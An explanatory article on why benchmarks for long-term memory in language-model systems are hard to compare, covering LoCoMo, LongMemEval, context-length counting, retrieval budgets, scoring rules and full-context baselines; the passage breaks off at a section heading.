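# Why Benchmarks for Long-Term Memory in Language-Model Systems Are Hard to Compare

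## What is long-term memory in a language-model system, and how is it tested?

Long-term memory, in a system built on a large language model, is the ability to keep information from earlier conversations or actions and use it after they end. A language model on its own reads text, writes more text, and keeps nothing from the exchange. Models read and write in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Text that a user typed last month affects today's answer only if some component puts it back into that window, or if the model itself changed when it first read the text.

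Developers add memory to chat assistants because assistants are more useful when they have information about the user. They also add it to agents, which are language models that act over many steps by browsing websites, calling other software or writing code. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests with known answers. A memory benchmark includes a history of past conversations or actions for the system to remember and a way to score how the system uses that history. Dozens of these benchmarks now exist, and most produce a percentage. These percentages are hard to compare, partly because of the number of steps between a remark and the answer that depends on it.

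### One fact, from remark to answer

Suppose a user mentions a 45-minute drive to work while asking an assistant to recommend podcasts. Five weeks later, in a new conversation, the user asks how long the commute is. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built similar test histories for *LongMemEval*, a benchmark for chat assistants. They had a language model play the user and told it to reveal facts indirectly, for instance by asking for help with car insurance instead of saying it had bought a car.

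The memory system retains the fact over the five weeks. It first stores the exchange, either word for word or as a note written by a language model, such as "commutes 45 minutes by car". Notes are short, so reading them takes little compute, but any detail left out of a note is lost. Wu and colleagues found that replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts lowered the accuracy of the final answers overall, though extracted facts helped with questions that combine several conversations. In August 2024, they also tested two commercial assistants that kept notes on their users. Coze often failed to record facts that the user gave indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on.

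The system writes to a store, which one can picture as a list of key-value pairs (k₁, v₁), (k₂, v₂) and so on. The value v is the text that the system later returns, and the key k is what a search compares with the question. The simplest design uses the text as its own key.

A store also has to change. If the user moves to an office 20 minutes away, the 45-minute record becomes a stale memory, one that was true when the system stored it and that events have since overtaken. Memory corruption is a different fault: the record misstates what the user said or did, because a summarizing step turned 45 into 54, say, or because somebody planted a false entry. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey, writes the whole process as a loop:

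aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the current input, M the contents of memory, R the retrieval step, g the current goals, and π the model that produces the answer or action a. U is the step that writes and updates memory, and it also uses feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. Because what the system does changes its memory, which then affects what it does next, a single bad write can harm many later steps.

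When the question about the commute arrives, the memory system searches the store for the evidence, the passages of the history that the question depends on. In this example, the evidence is the podcast request. A language model, called the answering model, then reads what the memory system returns and writes the reply. Retrieval recall is the share of questions for which the evidence is among the retrieved passages, and answer accuracy is the share of questions the answering model gets right. A retrieval budget limits how much text, or how many memory calls, the answering model may use for one question.

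Small design choices can affect both retrieval recall and answer accuracy. In one LongMemEval experiment, each record held a single exchange, and the system fetched five records per question. Adding extracted facts to the keys, without changing the stored text, raised retrieval recall from 58.2% to 64.4%. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the answering model, answer accuracy rose from 61.5% to 65.7%.

### Memory outside the model and memory built into it

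In the example, the record of the commute is kept in an external store, which can be a collection of text, a database or a graph that people can open and read. MemGPT and Mem0 are two well-known systems of this kind. MemGPT is modeled on how operating systems move data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. The context window serves as the fast memory, while a searchable log of all past messages and an archive of documents serve as the disk. The model moves material between them by calling functions. In Mem0, a language model adds to and corrects the records as conversations proceed.

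The alternative is memory built into the model, either in its weights (the numbers that training sets) or in an internal state it carries forward as it reads. Titans, for example, has a memory module that keeps changing while the model is in use. *Memory-Augmented Transformers* (Omidi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Titans writes to this module only when the incoming text is surprising enough, measured by how badly the model predicted it. MemoryLLM keeps a pool of numerical vectors inside the model and updates them during use. Recurrent memory transformers read a long text piece by piece and pass a compact state from each piece to the next.

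Nobody can open such a model and find the line with "45 minutes" in it. Du writes that memory kept in the weights is hard to inspect and hard to delete from, and that updating it takes a lot of computation because each new fact requires further training. The last problem is smaller for designs like Titans, which update themselves during ordinary use, but the first two remain. Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, observe that memory encoded in model parameters is still largely confined to academic research. Their own benchmark focuses on text histories and external databases, as do most others.

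External stores usually depend on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program cuts text into passages and builds an index of them. Some indexes use words, and the standard formula for ranking passages by shared words is BM25. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to passages so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program ranks the passages against a question and pastes the top few into the context window with it. The original 2020 version of RAG searched Wikipedia, while memory systems use the method to search the user's own past. Ranking is the weak point, because a question may not resemble the passage needed to answer it. "How long is my commute?" is close enough to the podcast request, but "When should I leave for a nine o'clock meeting?" looks much less like it, even though it depends on the same evidence.

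Researchers disagree about what counts as memory in a language model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, include any persistent state written during training or use, provided the model can address it later and it reliably influences the output. This includes facts learned in the original training. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, exclude those facts and study only mechanisms inside the model that evolve over time or actively store and retrieve information. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, emphasize the life cycle of memory, meaning the decisions about what to store, when to revise it and when to delete it. In their view, a system can have a retriever or a long context window and still lack reliable long-term memory.

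If the whole history fits into the context window, a model can answer the commute question without a memory system. Hu and colleagues include such models among the "memory agents" they test, while Du insists that long context is not memory. Under either definition, a benchmark needs to include a model given the whole history as a control.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every memory benchmark has a history, a set of questions or tasks, an answer key, a scoring rule, and some baselines for comparison. LongMemEval formalizes this for conversations. Each test item has four parts (**S**, q, t, a), where **S** is a series of dated chat sessions, q the question, t the date of the question, and a the answer. The system receives the sessions one at a time, in order, and the question only after the last one, so it has to decide what to keep before it knows the question. To build **S**, Wu and colleagues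 placed the few sessions that contain the evidence among unrelated ones, some simulated and some from public collections of chats. The answer is a short phrase or, for open-ended questions, a description of what a good reply would contain.

The older scoring rules count the words a reply shares with the answer key, which can penalize correct replies and reward wrong ones. F1 combines precision (the share of words in the reply that also occur in the key) and recall (the share of words in the key that also occur in the reply) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the key is "45 minutes", the correct reply "Your commute takes 45 minutes" has precision 2/5 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.57. The wrong reply "54 minutes" gets 0.50. Another common measure, BLEU-1, is essentially precision with a penalty for replies that are too short, and it gives the wrong reply a higher score (0.50)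 than the correct one (0.40). "Three quarters of an hour" is also correct but scores zero on both measures.

For this reason, many benchmarks now use a language model, called a judge, to mark replies against the answer key. Wu and colleagues reported that their judge, a version of GPT-4o with prompts written for each type of question, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. They measured that agreement for one judge, with one set of prompts, on one benchmark. *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) uses the smaller GPT-4o-mini to mark LongMemEval replies, and reports the mean and spread of three runs.

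The most important baseline is full context, in which the answering model reads the whole history without a memory system. If a memory system is no more accurate than this baseline, it is only worth using if it is cheaper or faster. A second control gives the answering model only the evidence, which shows roughly how well it could do with perfect retrieval. On the shorter of LongMemEval's two standard histories, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly from the evidence alone and 60.6% from the full history. Better retrieval could therefore raise accuracy by about 26 points, but on its own would probably not fix the 13% of questions that GPT-4o missed even when given only the evidence.

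A third control withholds the whole history to identify questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or by guessing. Papers on new systems also tend to include a plain RAG baseline. The baseline in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* splits the dialogue into chunks of 4,096 tokens and retrieves them by embedding.

### The main benchmarks

LoCoMo is the oldest of the benchmarks that memory developers now routinely report. Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, objecting that earlier work tested dialogues of no more than five sessions. To get longer dialogues, they gave language-model agents invented personas and timelines of life events, had them chat over many sessions, and employed people to check and edit the results. LoCoMo has three tasks (answering questions, summarizing events, and continuing a dialogue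 that includes images), but memory papers mostly report question answering.

Even the size of LoCoMo varies by source. Wu and colleagues describe it as 50 conversations, and Hu and colleagues list 7,512 questions. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) uses ten conversations and 1,540 questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) explains part of the difference, since it starts with 1,986 questions and drops the adversarial category.

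In LongMemEval, unlike LoCoMo, one party to the conversation is an assistant. LongMemEval also has a separate history for each of its 500 questions, whereas LoCoMo asks many questions about each conversation. Processing a new history for every question takes a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues merged the LongMemEval material into five long dialogues with 300 questions. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) introduced BEAM, which also consists of conversations with an assistant. A generator writes each long dialogue in BEAM as a coherent whole, while LongMemEval stitches sessions together.

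Hu and colleagues' benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, tests four competencies. Accurate retrieval is finding the right passage for a question. Test-time learning is picking up a new skill during use, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories after seeing labeled examples. Long-range understanding is drawing on an entire text, as in summarizing a novel. Selective forgetting is revising or discarding what later information contradicts. The researchers took most of the material from existing tests for long texts, cut it into chunks, and fed the chunks to the systems in order. They also added two new datasets, one of them for selective forgetting.

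Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with agents. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected records of web agents working on customized shopping, forum and office-software sites. They wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would have learned there: where things are on a page, how the site responds to an action, which steps a job takes, and what tends to go wrong. They filtered the questions against strong models, and the best model they tried answered only 14.1% correctly without the records. *MemoryArena* (2026) scores agents on completing tasks instead of answering questions. Its agents work through chains of subtasks over several sessions, in areas such as web shopping, group travel planning and formal reasoning, and later subtasks depend on what the agent found out or decided in earlier ones. *Harness the Memory* (2026) describes three versions of the score: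 the share of tasks whose final subtask the agent solves, the share of subtasks solved, and a score that gives partial credit for meeting some of the constraints.

*BABILong* (2024) is the benchmark to know for built-in memory. It scatters short facts through long stretches of ordinary prose and tests 20 kinds of reasoning about them, such as chaining facts together or counting. The paper compares ordinary long-context models and RAG with recurrent memory transformers. The recurrent memory transformers, after training on the task, did best among the methods for extending context.

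| Benchmark | Source | History | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (2024) | Maharana and colleagues | Simulated chats between two people, edited by hand | Questions; also event summaries and dialogue with images | F1 originally; later papers add BLEU-1 and a judge |
| LongMemEval (2024) | Wu and colleagues | Chats between a user and an assistant, one history per question | 500 questions | Judge; retrieval recall where the system exposes it |
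| LongMemEval-V2 (2026) | Wu and colleagues | Records of web agents at work, with text and images | 451 questions | Text matching or judge; also response time |
| MemoryAgentBench (2025) | Hu and colleagues | Documents, novels, dialogues and lists of facts, fed in chunks | 2,071 questions on four competencies | Accuracy, recall of recommended items, or F1, depending on the dataset |
| BEAM (2025) | *Beyond a Million Tokens* | Generated long chats between a user and an assistant | 2,000 questions | Judge |
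| MemoryArena (2026) | *MemoryArena* | The agent's own earlier sessions | Chains of dependent subtasks, 4,850 subtasks in all | Tasks and subtasks completed |
| BABILong (2024) | *BABILong* | Facts scattered through long prose | 20 kinds of reasoning task | Accuracy |

### When two scores compare memory

Two scores can be used to compare memory systems only if everything else that affects the scores is the same. For a question-answering benchmark, this includes the history, questions, answer key, answering model and its instructions, judge, and retrieval budget. If one memory system scores 80% and another 70%, but the first used a stronger answering model, the ten-point difference could come from either the memory system or the answering model.

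Differences of that size can arise without any change in the memory. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o exactly the evidence it needed, changing the format of the evidence and the instructions for reading it changed accuracy by up to ten points. Systems that use the same named method can also work differently. *Harness the Memory* includes two systems that search with BM25, one of its own and one that comes with MemoryArena, and they write and retrieve entries differently.

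Researchers disagree about how much of a typical score comes from memory. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, results on these benchmarks increasingly reflect the underlying model's reasoning rather than the memory's design. Du holds that adding memory to a system without it often makes a larger difference than switching language models. Both may be right. Any functioning memory should greatly improve a system that otherwise forgets everything, while the difference between two competent memory systems could easily be smaller than the effect of changing the model.

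LongMemEval-V2 comes closest to building the condition into its design. A memory system must provide two operations: Insert, which takes in one record of past work, and Query, which returns material for a question. The benchmark cuts the returned material to a fixed token limit and always passes it to the same answering model. Memory systems can still use very different amounts of computation before they return anything. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose coding agent that searched the records as files took about 182 seconds per question, nearly seven times as long as their faster retrieval method. The paper therefore reports response time alongside accuracy.

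Such control is rare, and researchers surveying the field criticized its absence in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Omidi and colleagues described "fragmented evaluation methodologies that prevent systematic cross-architecture comparisons". The same year, Zhang and colleagues objected to "fragmented evaluation lenses" and proposed running every model on the same data in parallel settings, with and without retrieval, to separate the model's ability from the information available to it. In 2026, Han and colleagues found that evaluation "remains fragmented".

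Omidi and colleagues are the most specific about the causes, and they name three. Benchmarks follow inconsistent protocols for context length. Some mainly reward a system for retrieving a fact, while others mainly reward it for reasoning with the fact. And they mostly omit tests of robustness and long-term adaptation. Robustness here covers deliberate attacks, memory corruption, and distribution shift, which occurs when the facts, questions or tasks a system is given later differ from those developers built or tuned it on. Long-term adaptation means using experience kept from earlier tasks to do better on later ones, as when an assistant that has planned ten of a user's trips plans the eleventh better.

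The other surveys partly overlap with this list. Han and colleagues want benchmarks to distinguish real use of memory from pattern matching in a long text, and suggest removing, corrupting, delaying or replacing the stored records to see whether the answers change. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, classified 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving information than to governing, repairing or discarding it. Omidi and colleagues called robustness tests "absent", which is now somewhat too strong, since MemoryAgentBench scores selective forgetting and LongMemEval has included questions about changed facts since 2024. But both test honest updates, where the history itself contains the correction.

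## What does a benchmark's stated context length measure?

Omidi and colleagues' first explanation for why memory scores are hard to compare was that benchmarks handle context length inconsistently. Part of the trouble is that "context length" can mean four different amounts of text:

- history length: the tokens in the past conversations or actions that the benchmark supplies
- reading unit: the tokens that the memory system takes in at one time while it builds its store
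- store size: the tokens that the system keeps afterwards
- answer context: the tokens that the answering model receives along with the question

A benchmark's stated number is normally the history length. The other three depend on the memory system and can differ greatly from it. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven memory systems on LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, where a typical history is about 115,000 tokens long. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the answering model, LightMem kept an average of 9,670 tokens per history and scored 77%, while Mem-T kept 489,100, over four times the length of a typical history, and scored 78%.

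Those two systems differ in many ways besides store size. *MEMREFINE* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) varied only store size. It took finished stores and had a language model delete, merge or keep pairs of similar records until each store shrank to a set fraction of its original size. The history and the questions stayed the same. With one type of store on LoCoMo, F1 was 0.401 for the full store, 0.390 at half size and 0.363 at 30%. Removing 70% of the store lowered F1 by only about a tenth, which suggests that store size is a poor measure of how much useful information a system has kept.

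### How tokenizers, truncation and ingestion change the counts

The same conversation has a different length in tokens for different families of models, because they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Researchers also differ in what they count. For LongMemEval-S, *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* gives an average of 105,000 tokens, while He and colleagues give a median of about 115,000 in one place and an average of 106,000 in another. Their index of the histories for a RAG baseline came to 122,500 tokens, partly because they put a date on every passage and let neighboring passages overlap.

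Truncation, or cutting off whatever exceeds a limit, can shrink any of the four amounts without changing the number in the benchmark's description. When a history is too long for the model's window, He and colleagues' full-context baseline drops the earliest part, so the model no longer receives the full context. They also found truncation inside a memory system, Memory-R2, whose default settings limited how much its model could write while building the store. On LongMemEval-S, these limits cut off about 12% of the calls that built the store, and whole blocks of updates were lost, so He and colleagues raised the limits.

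*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the average length of a LoCoMo conversation as 26,000 tokens. The paper's system stores at most 200 entries per conversation, each a single turn (one message by one speaker). It retrieves 60 entries and truncates prompts to about 3,000 tokens. LoCoMo conversations average nearly 600 turns, so the store can hold only about a third of a typical one. These settings are reasonable for training a small model on a single graphics processor, but a reader who sees only the 26,000-token figure would not guess that the answering model reads at most about 3,000 tokens.

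A benchmark can feed the history to the memory system (a step called ingestion) all at once, by session (as in LongMemEval) or by chunk (as in MemoryAgentBench). A system that receives everything at once can process a fact from March together with its June update before storing anything, while one that receives the history by session has to store the March fact first and correct it later.

The reading unit can also suit one benchmark but not another. SimpleMem reads 40 messages at a time by default, a setting chosen for LoCoMo. On other benchmarks this setting groups unrelated sessions together, so He and colleagues reduced it to ten. When they cut histories into fixed-size pieces for their RAG baseline, ignoring turn boundaries, answer accuracy on LongMemEval-S fell from 77.6% to 69.4% with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. The official LongMemEval script for LightMem reads only the user's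 side of each conversation. With the same model, LightMem scored 70.6% this way and 78.8% when it read both sides.

Systems also differ in how often they read the text. The hundred histories that the researchers used with GPT-5.6 Luna contain about 11.5 million tokens. A system called A-Mem used 174 million language-model tokens to build and maintain its stores for them, about 15 times as many as the histories contain. LightMem used 5.2 million, fewer than the histories contain, so its language model cannot have read all of the original text.

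### How long the benchmarks are

Published lengths for LoCoMo range from about 9,000 to 26,000 tokens, partly because the dataset changed. Maharana and colleagues first released 50 conversations, which they described as averaging 300 turns and 9,000 tokens. One of the developers, posting on GitHub as adymaharana, later explained that the team had kept only the longest of these for the version evaluated in their conference paper. That version has ten conversations. *MemMark* (2026) gives their average length as 16,618 tokens. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives an average of 17,390 tokens and 588 turns. By its count, the shortest of the ten has 10,424 tokens, which is more than the original average.

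Some papers still use the old numbers. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes LoCoMo as 50 conversations of about 300 turns. *Convomem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025) describes it as ten conversations of about 9,000 tokens, which combines the number of conversations in the new release with the conversation length of the old one.

Among the higher figures, He and colleagues put the average at 20,400 tokens, *Organize then Retrieve* (2026) at more than 20,000, *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline* at about 24,000, and He, Lin and colleagues at 26,000. These papers appear to use the same ten conversations, so they probably count tokens differently. Adding a three-token speaker label to each of 588 turns lengthens a conversation by almost 1,800 tokens. Each conversation also has about 91 images on average, and researchers may or may not count their captions. Differences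 in labels, captions and tokenizers could easily account for several thousand tokens, but it is unclear whether they explain the whole gap.

Published lengths also differ for LongMemEval-M, the longer version of LongMemEval. Pakhomov and colleagues list it at 1.5 million tokens, while He and colleagues report an average of 1.04 million. A million-token context window would hold nearly all of a history by the lower count, but only two thirds of it by the higher.

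| Benchmark | History length in tokens | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, first release | about 9,000 | Average of 50 conversations |
| LoCoMo, current release | 16,600 to 26,000 | Average of ten conversations, by different counts |
| LongMemEval-S | 105,000 to 115,000 | One history per question, most of it unrelated to the question |
| LongMemEval-M | 1.04 to 1.5 million | The same design with more unrelated sessions |
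| MemoryAgentBench | 193,000 | Average over novels, dialogues, labeled examples and lists of facts |
| BEAM | about 100,000 to 10 million | Generated conversations of several set lengths |
| BABILong | up to 10 million | A few short facts plus as much book text as the tester wants |

The average for MemoryAgentBench comes from He and colleagues. The upper limit for BEAM comes from a guide to memory benchmarks by Mem0, the company behind the memory system of the same name. A single average for BEAM would be close to meaningless, so a BEAM score needs to be reported with the length of the conversations that produced it.

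These lengths count all the text, including text that isn't worth remembering. Lengthening a BABILong history adds book text for the system to ignore but no new facts. LongMemEval is less extreme, but most of its text is still filler for any one question. In LongMemEval-S, He and colleagues counted 896 turns of evidence for the 479 questions that have any, or about two turns per question in a history of 115,000 tokens. Pakhomov and colleagues add that the filler LongMemEval borrows from public chat collections has a different style, so a system might pick out the relevant sessions by how they are written. If so, the effective search is smaller than the token count suggests.

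Length is a poor guide to difficulty across benchmarks. He and colleagues ran the same simple retrieval method, with Qwen3.6-27B as the answering model, on more than a dozen benchmarks. It scored 75.3% on LoCoMo and 77.6% on LongMemEval-S, which is about five times as long. It scored 82.7% on EverMemBench-MCQ, with histories of 549,000 tokens, and 48.4% on AMA-Bench, with histories of 32,400. EverMemBench-MCQ is multiple choice, so guessing can raise scores, but that is unlikely to explain a 34-point lead over the much shorter AMA-Bench.

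### When the whole history fits in the window

A LoCoMo conversation fits many times over into the context windows of current models, which hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A memory system's high score on such a conversation does not show that the memory was necessary, because the answering model could have read the whole conversation itself. The score may not even show that the system selected anything, since a system that stores the conversation word for word and returns 20,000 tokens per question reproduces the full-context baseline.

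Memory is necessary only if the answering model can't read the whole history at question time. An experimenter can ensure this by making the history longer or by limiting the context. *Organize then Retrieve* allows each method 10,000 tokens of context on LoCoMo, about half of what the method would use without a limit.

Pakhomov and colleagues at Salesforce argue that most users of chat assistants have too little conversation history to need a memory system. Their benchmark, ConvoMem, has 75,336 questions, and they can place the evidence for each in a history of 2 to 300 conversations. They compared Google's Gemini 2.5 models, given the entire history, with the memory system Mem0.

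Full context was much more accurate than Mem0. On questions about users' preferences, it was 77–90% accurate, depending on the length of the history, against 30–45% for Mem0. On questions that require an unstated connection, such as what to do this weekend when the user broke an ankle weeks ago, full context was 63–82% accurate and Mem0 25–45%. The gap was smaller, at 15 to 25 points, for plain facts the user had stated, and it grew with the number of facts a question needed. At 300 conversations, accuracy on questions that depended on six separate messages was about 83% with full context and 25% with Mem0.

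The paper's best-known number is a threshold of about 150 conversations, beyond which it recommends something other than full context. The threshold marks where the researchers judged full context too expensive and too slow, not where it stopped working. At 300 conversations, full context was still more accurate than Mem0, but a reply cost about nine cents and took 23 seconds, compared with around a tenth of a cent and 3 to 7 seconds for Mem0. The researchers' judgment will shift as models get cheaper and faster, and the paper is not quite consistent about it, since elsewhere Mem0 becomes the default choice after 50 to 100 conversations.

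The 150-conversation threshold is also hard to convert into tokens. The longest ConvoMem histories have 300 conversations and about 3 million tokens. At that average of 10,000 tokens per conversation, 150 conversations would be 1.5 million tokens, too many for a million-token window. But the researchers also estimate that an hour of chat a day produces 100,000 tokens in four weeks. At that rate, 150 daily conversations would be about 540,000 tokens, which would fit.

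The experiment is good evidence that a memory product can do worse than rereading every conversation (full context), but weaker evidence about memory systems in general, because Mem0 was the only existing one tested. The researchers also tested their own alternative, which extracts relevant information from blocks of ten conversations and answers from the extracts. On unstated-connection questions at 300 conversations, it scored 70.8% against 63.5% for full context when there was one piece of evidence, but 57.7% against 65.5% when there were two.

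### Fitting is not using

A model may accept a long text and still fail to use it, as the better results with extracts than with the full text suggest. This is the main reply to ConvoMem's argument. Researchers distinguish a model's nominal context length, the size of its window, from its effective context length, the longest input on which it still performs to some chosen standard. RULER, a 2024 benchmark from Nvidia researchers, tested models with advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens and found that only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. NoLiMa, from 2025, made the relevant passage harder to find by giving it almost no words in common with the question. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of NoLiMa's questions correctly on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Effective length therefore depends on the task as well as on the model.

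Models have improved greatly since, but the gap has not closed. He et al. gave three models the full LongMemEval-S history and, separately, only the evidence.

| Answering model | Full history | Evidence only | Two-round RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.6% | 73.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.4% | 84.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 92.8% | 90.0% |

In two-round RAG, the model reads the first set of retrieved passages, decides whether they are enough, and searches again if not. All three models did better with this method, which supplied only a few thousand tokens, than with the full history. The full history fits in the context window, so the models had the evidence either way, but they did worse when it came with 100,000 tokens of other text.

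In 2024, GPT-4o scored 26 points lower when given the full history than when given only the evidence. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap is 9 points. The two figures come from different prompts and judges, and the newer one is based on 100 questions, so it could be off by several points. The best current models may lose less, since the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting and tested no stronger model.

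They may also lose more accuracy on other tasks. On PersonaMem-v2, where the model must choose the reply that best suits what a user has implied about themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 43.6% with the full history and 69.7% with only the evidence. *Beyond a Million Tokens* reports that models with million-token windows struggle on BEAM as the dialogues lengthen.

This makes the full-context baseline harder to interpret. A memory system that beats it may have retained and organized information well, or it may just have given the answering model less text to process. A plain retrieval baseline helps separate these explanations because it also shortens the text but does nothing else to it.

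### The retrieval budget and Retrieval Scope

Plain retrieval is a fair control only if its retrieval budget matches the memory system's. Most papers set this budget as a top-k, where the system returns the k highest-ranked records for the question. For example, *Memory Type Varies* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the top three turns for LongMemEval and the top ten for LoCoMo. Using the same k for every system can be unfair, because a record can be a single sentence in one system and a summary of a whole session in another.

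LoCoMo shows how much this matters, because it includes both conversations and session summaries. According to *MemMark*, an average turn has 29.8 tokens and an average session summary has 132.4. Suppose system A stores all 588 turns of a conversation, about 17,500 tokens, and system B stores only the 27 session summaries, about 3,600 tokens. With k = 10, A returns 298 tokens and B returns 1,324.

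He and colleagues propose a different measure, Retrieval Scope, which they average over all questions:

Retrieval Scope = tokens in the records that the language model reads for a question / tokens in all the records that the system could retrieve

The numerator includes everything the model reads between the start of retrieval and the answer, even records it discards. In the example, A and B use the same k, but A's Retrieval Scope is 298 / 17,500, or 1.7% of everything A has stored, and B's is 1,324 / 3,600, or 37%.

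There is no single correct way to equalize this. If both systems have to return about 300 tokens, B returns two summaries. If both have to return 1.7% of their stores, B returns 61 tokens, less than half of one summary. He et al. ran into the same difficulty with OpenViking, which keeps a small number of large records, so they gave it a fixed k. For the other systems, they adjusted k until each one's Retrieval Scope was roughly equal to or above that of plain one-round RAG.

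These adjustments changed scores as much as the choice of memory system does. Raising A-Mem's k from its default of 5 to 15 lifted its accuracy on LongMemEval-S from 73% to 84% with GPT-5.6 Luna. With Qwen3.6-27B, raising k from 5 to 10 lifted HippoRAG2 from 68.2% to 78.2%. But more text is not always better. PlugMem improved from 63.6% to 75.8% when the researchers cut its k from 30 to 15.

Retrieval Scope has its own weakness, because the same share amounts to more text when the store is larger. The next table gives results on LongMemEval-S with GPT-5.6 Luna. Multiplying store size by Retrieval Scope roughly estimates how much stored text the model read per question.

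| System | Store size (tokens) | Retrieval Scope | Tokens read per question | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG, one round | 122,500 | 1.91% | about 2,300 | 82% |
| RAG, two rounds | 122,500 | 2.75% | about 3,400 | 90% |
| LightMem | 9,670 | 3.48% | about 340 | 77% |
| MemOS | 44,700 | 2.20% | about 980 | 78% |
| A-Mem | 188,500 | 2.28% | about 4,300 | 84% |
| Mem-T | 489,100 | 2.69% | about 13,200 | 78% |

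LightMem has a higher Retrieval Scope than Mem-T, yet its model read about one fortieth as much text. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not equalize token budgets and was not meant to. It prevents a system from losing only because its default settings show the model a small part of what it stored. The absolute number of tokens is more useful for judging cost or how much the answering model had to read, and a paper could easily report both.

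With these controls in place, the memory systems did poorly. Testing eleven systems with three answering models on three benchmarks gave 99 comparisons with each version of RAG. The memory systems won 22 against one-round RAG and only 9 against two-round RAG, which is harder to beat because it gets a second search. They also used far more compute, because RAG needs no language model to build its index.

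The researchers define a memory system's memory benefit as the questions it gets right and RAG gets wrong, and its memory tax as the questions it gets wrong and RAG gets right. They attribute the tax partly to facts that disappear when a system rewrites the history, and partly to facts that survive but become harder to find. SimpleMem's accuracy on LongMemEval-S with Qwen3.6-27B rose from 73.6% to 82.8% when it could search the original text as well as its own records, which supports that explanation.

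One objection is that LongMemEval-S mostly asks for facts stated outright, which plain retrieval finds best. He et al. agree that it favors retrieval, and none of the memory systems beat two-round RAG on it. Memory systems compared better with RAG on MINT-Eval, where many similar pieces of information compete and change over time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem-T and PlugMem beat two-round RAG by 3.9 and 3.3 points, but giving the model the full history scored higher still, at 39.7% against 38.4% for Mem-T.

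## Do the rankings change as the history grows?

He et al. compared their systems on histories of fixed length, but an assistant's history grows as long as someone uses it. A system that comes first on a short history could fall behind on a longer one, so a benchmark's ranking may hold only for histories close to the length tested.

Comparing scores on short and long histories is not enough to show whether length changes the rankings, because the questions usually differ too. *BioMem* (2026) sorted the questions of a medical benchmark by the number of past sessions behind them, from 2 to 238. A-Mem's accuracy fell from about 95% on the fifth of the questions with the shortest histories to 74% on the fifth with the longest, while accuracy with full context stayed high. The researchers warn that the questions with long histories may simply be harder.

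BEAM has the same problem. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly higher with full context than with plain retrieval on conversations of 100,000 tokens (0.280 against 0.269), but much lower on conversations of 500,000 tokens (0.200 against 0.291). This reversal may not be due only to the longer history, because the two lengths have different conversations and questions, and the longer conversations exceed the model's 128,000-token window in this test.

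### Growing the history around fixed evidence

A cleaner test keeps each question, its answer and its evidence the same, and adds only sessions unrelated to the question. Wu and colleagues introduced this method with LongMemEval. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (Shao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it in steps. It starts with a history that holds only the evidence for each question, on average 1.2 sessions and 4,200 tokens, then adds 100, 200, 300 and 400 irrelevant sessions. With 400 added, the average history is 1.03 million tokens.

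The history contains the evidence at every step of its growth, so if accuracy falls, either the memory system has lost the evidence or failed to return it, or the answering model has failed to use it. The added sessions are complete conversations, so some of them resemble the evidence, and a search can return them instead. Real histories also contain corrections and changes of mind, which the researchers left out to measure the effect of growth alone.

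In these tests, the answering model decides for itself when to search the memory and whether to search again. Shao and colleagues set a budget of B memory calls per question, with B = 2 in the main results, and computed five figures:

- Pass@B: the share of questions that the model answers correctly using at most B calls
- wrong-within-budget share: the share that it answers wrongly using at most B calls
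- over-budget share: the share on which it makes more than B calls, whether or not its final answer is right
- 90th percentile of memory calls: the smallest number of calls that is enough for at least 90% of the questions
- breakdown point: the number of added sessions at which Pass@B first falls below a chosen threshold, here 70%

Every question falls into exactly one of the first three groups, so Pass@B and the two failure shares sum to one. Suppose the model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly within two calls, and makes three or more calls on the other 15. Pass@2 is 60%, even if the model eventually answers those 15 correctly. The 90th percentile is at least three calls, because the model finished only 85 questions within two.

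### HippoRAG and LiCoMemory change places

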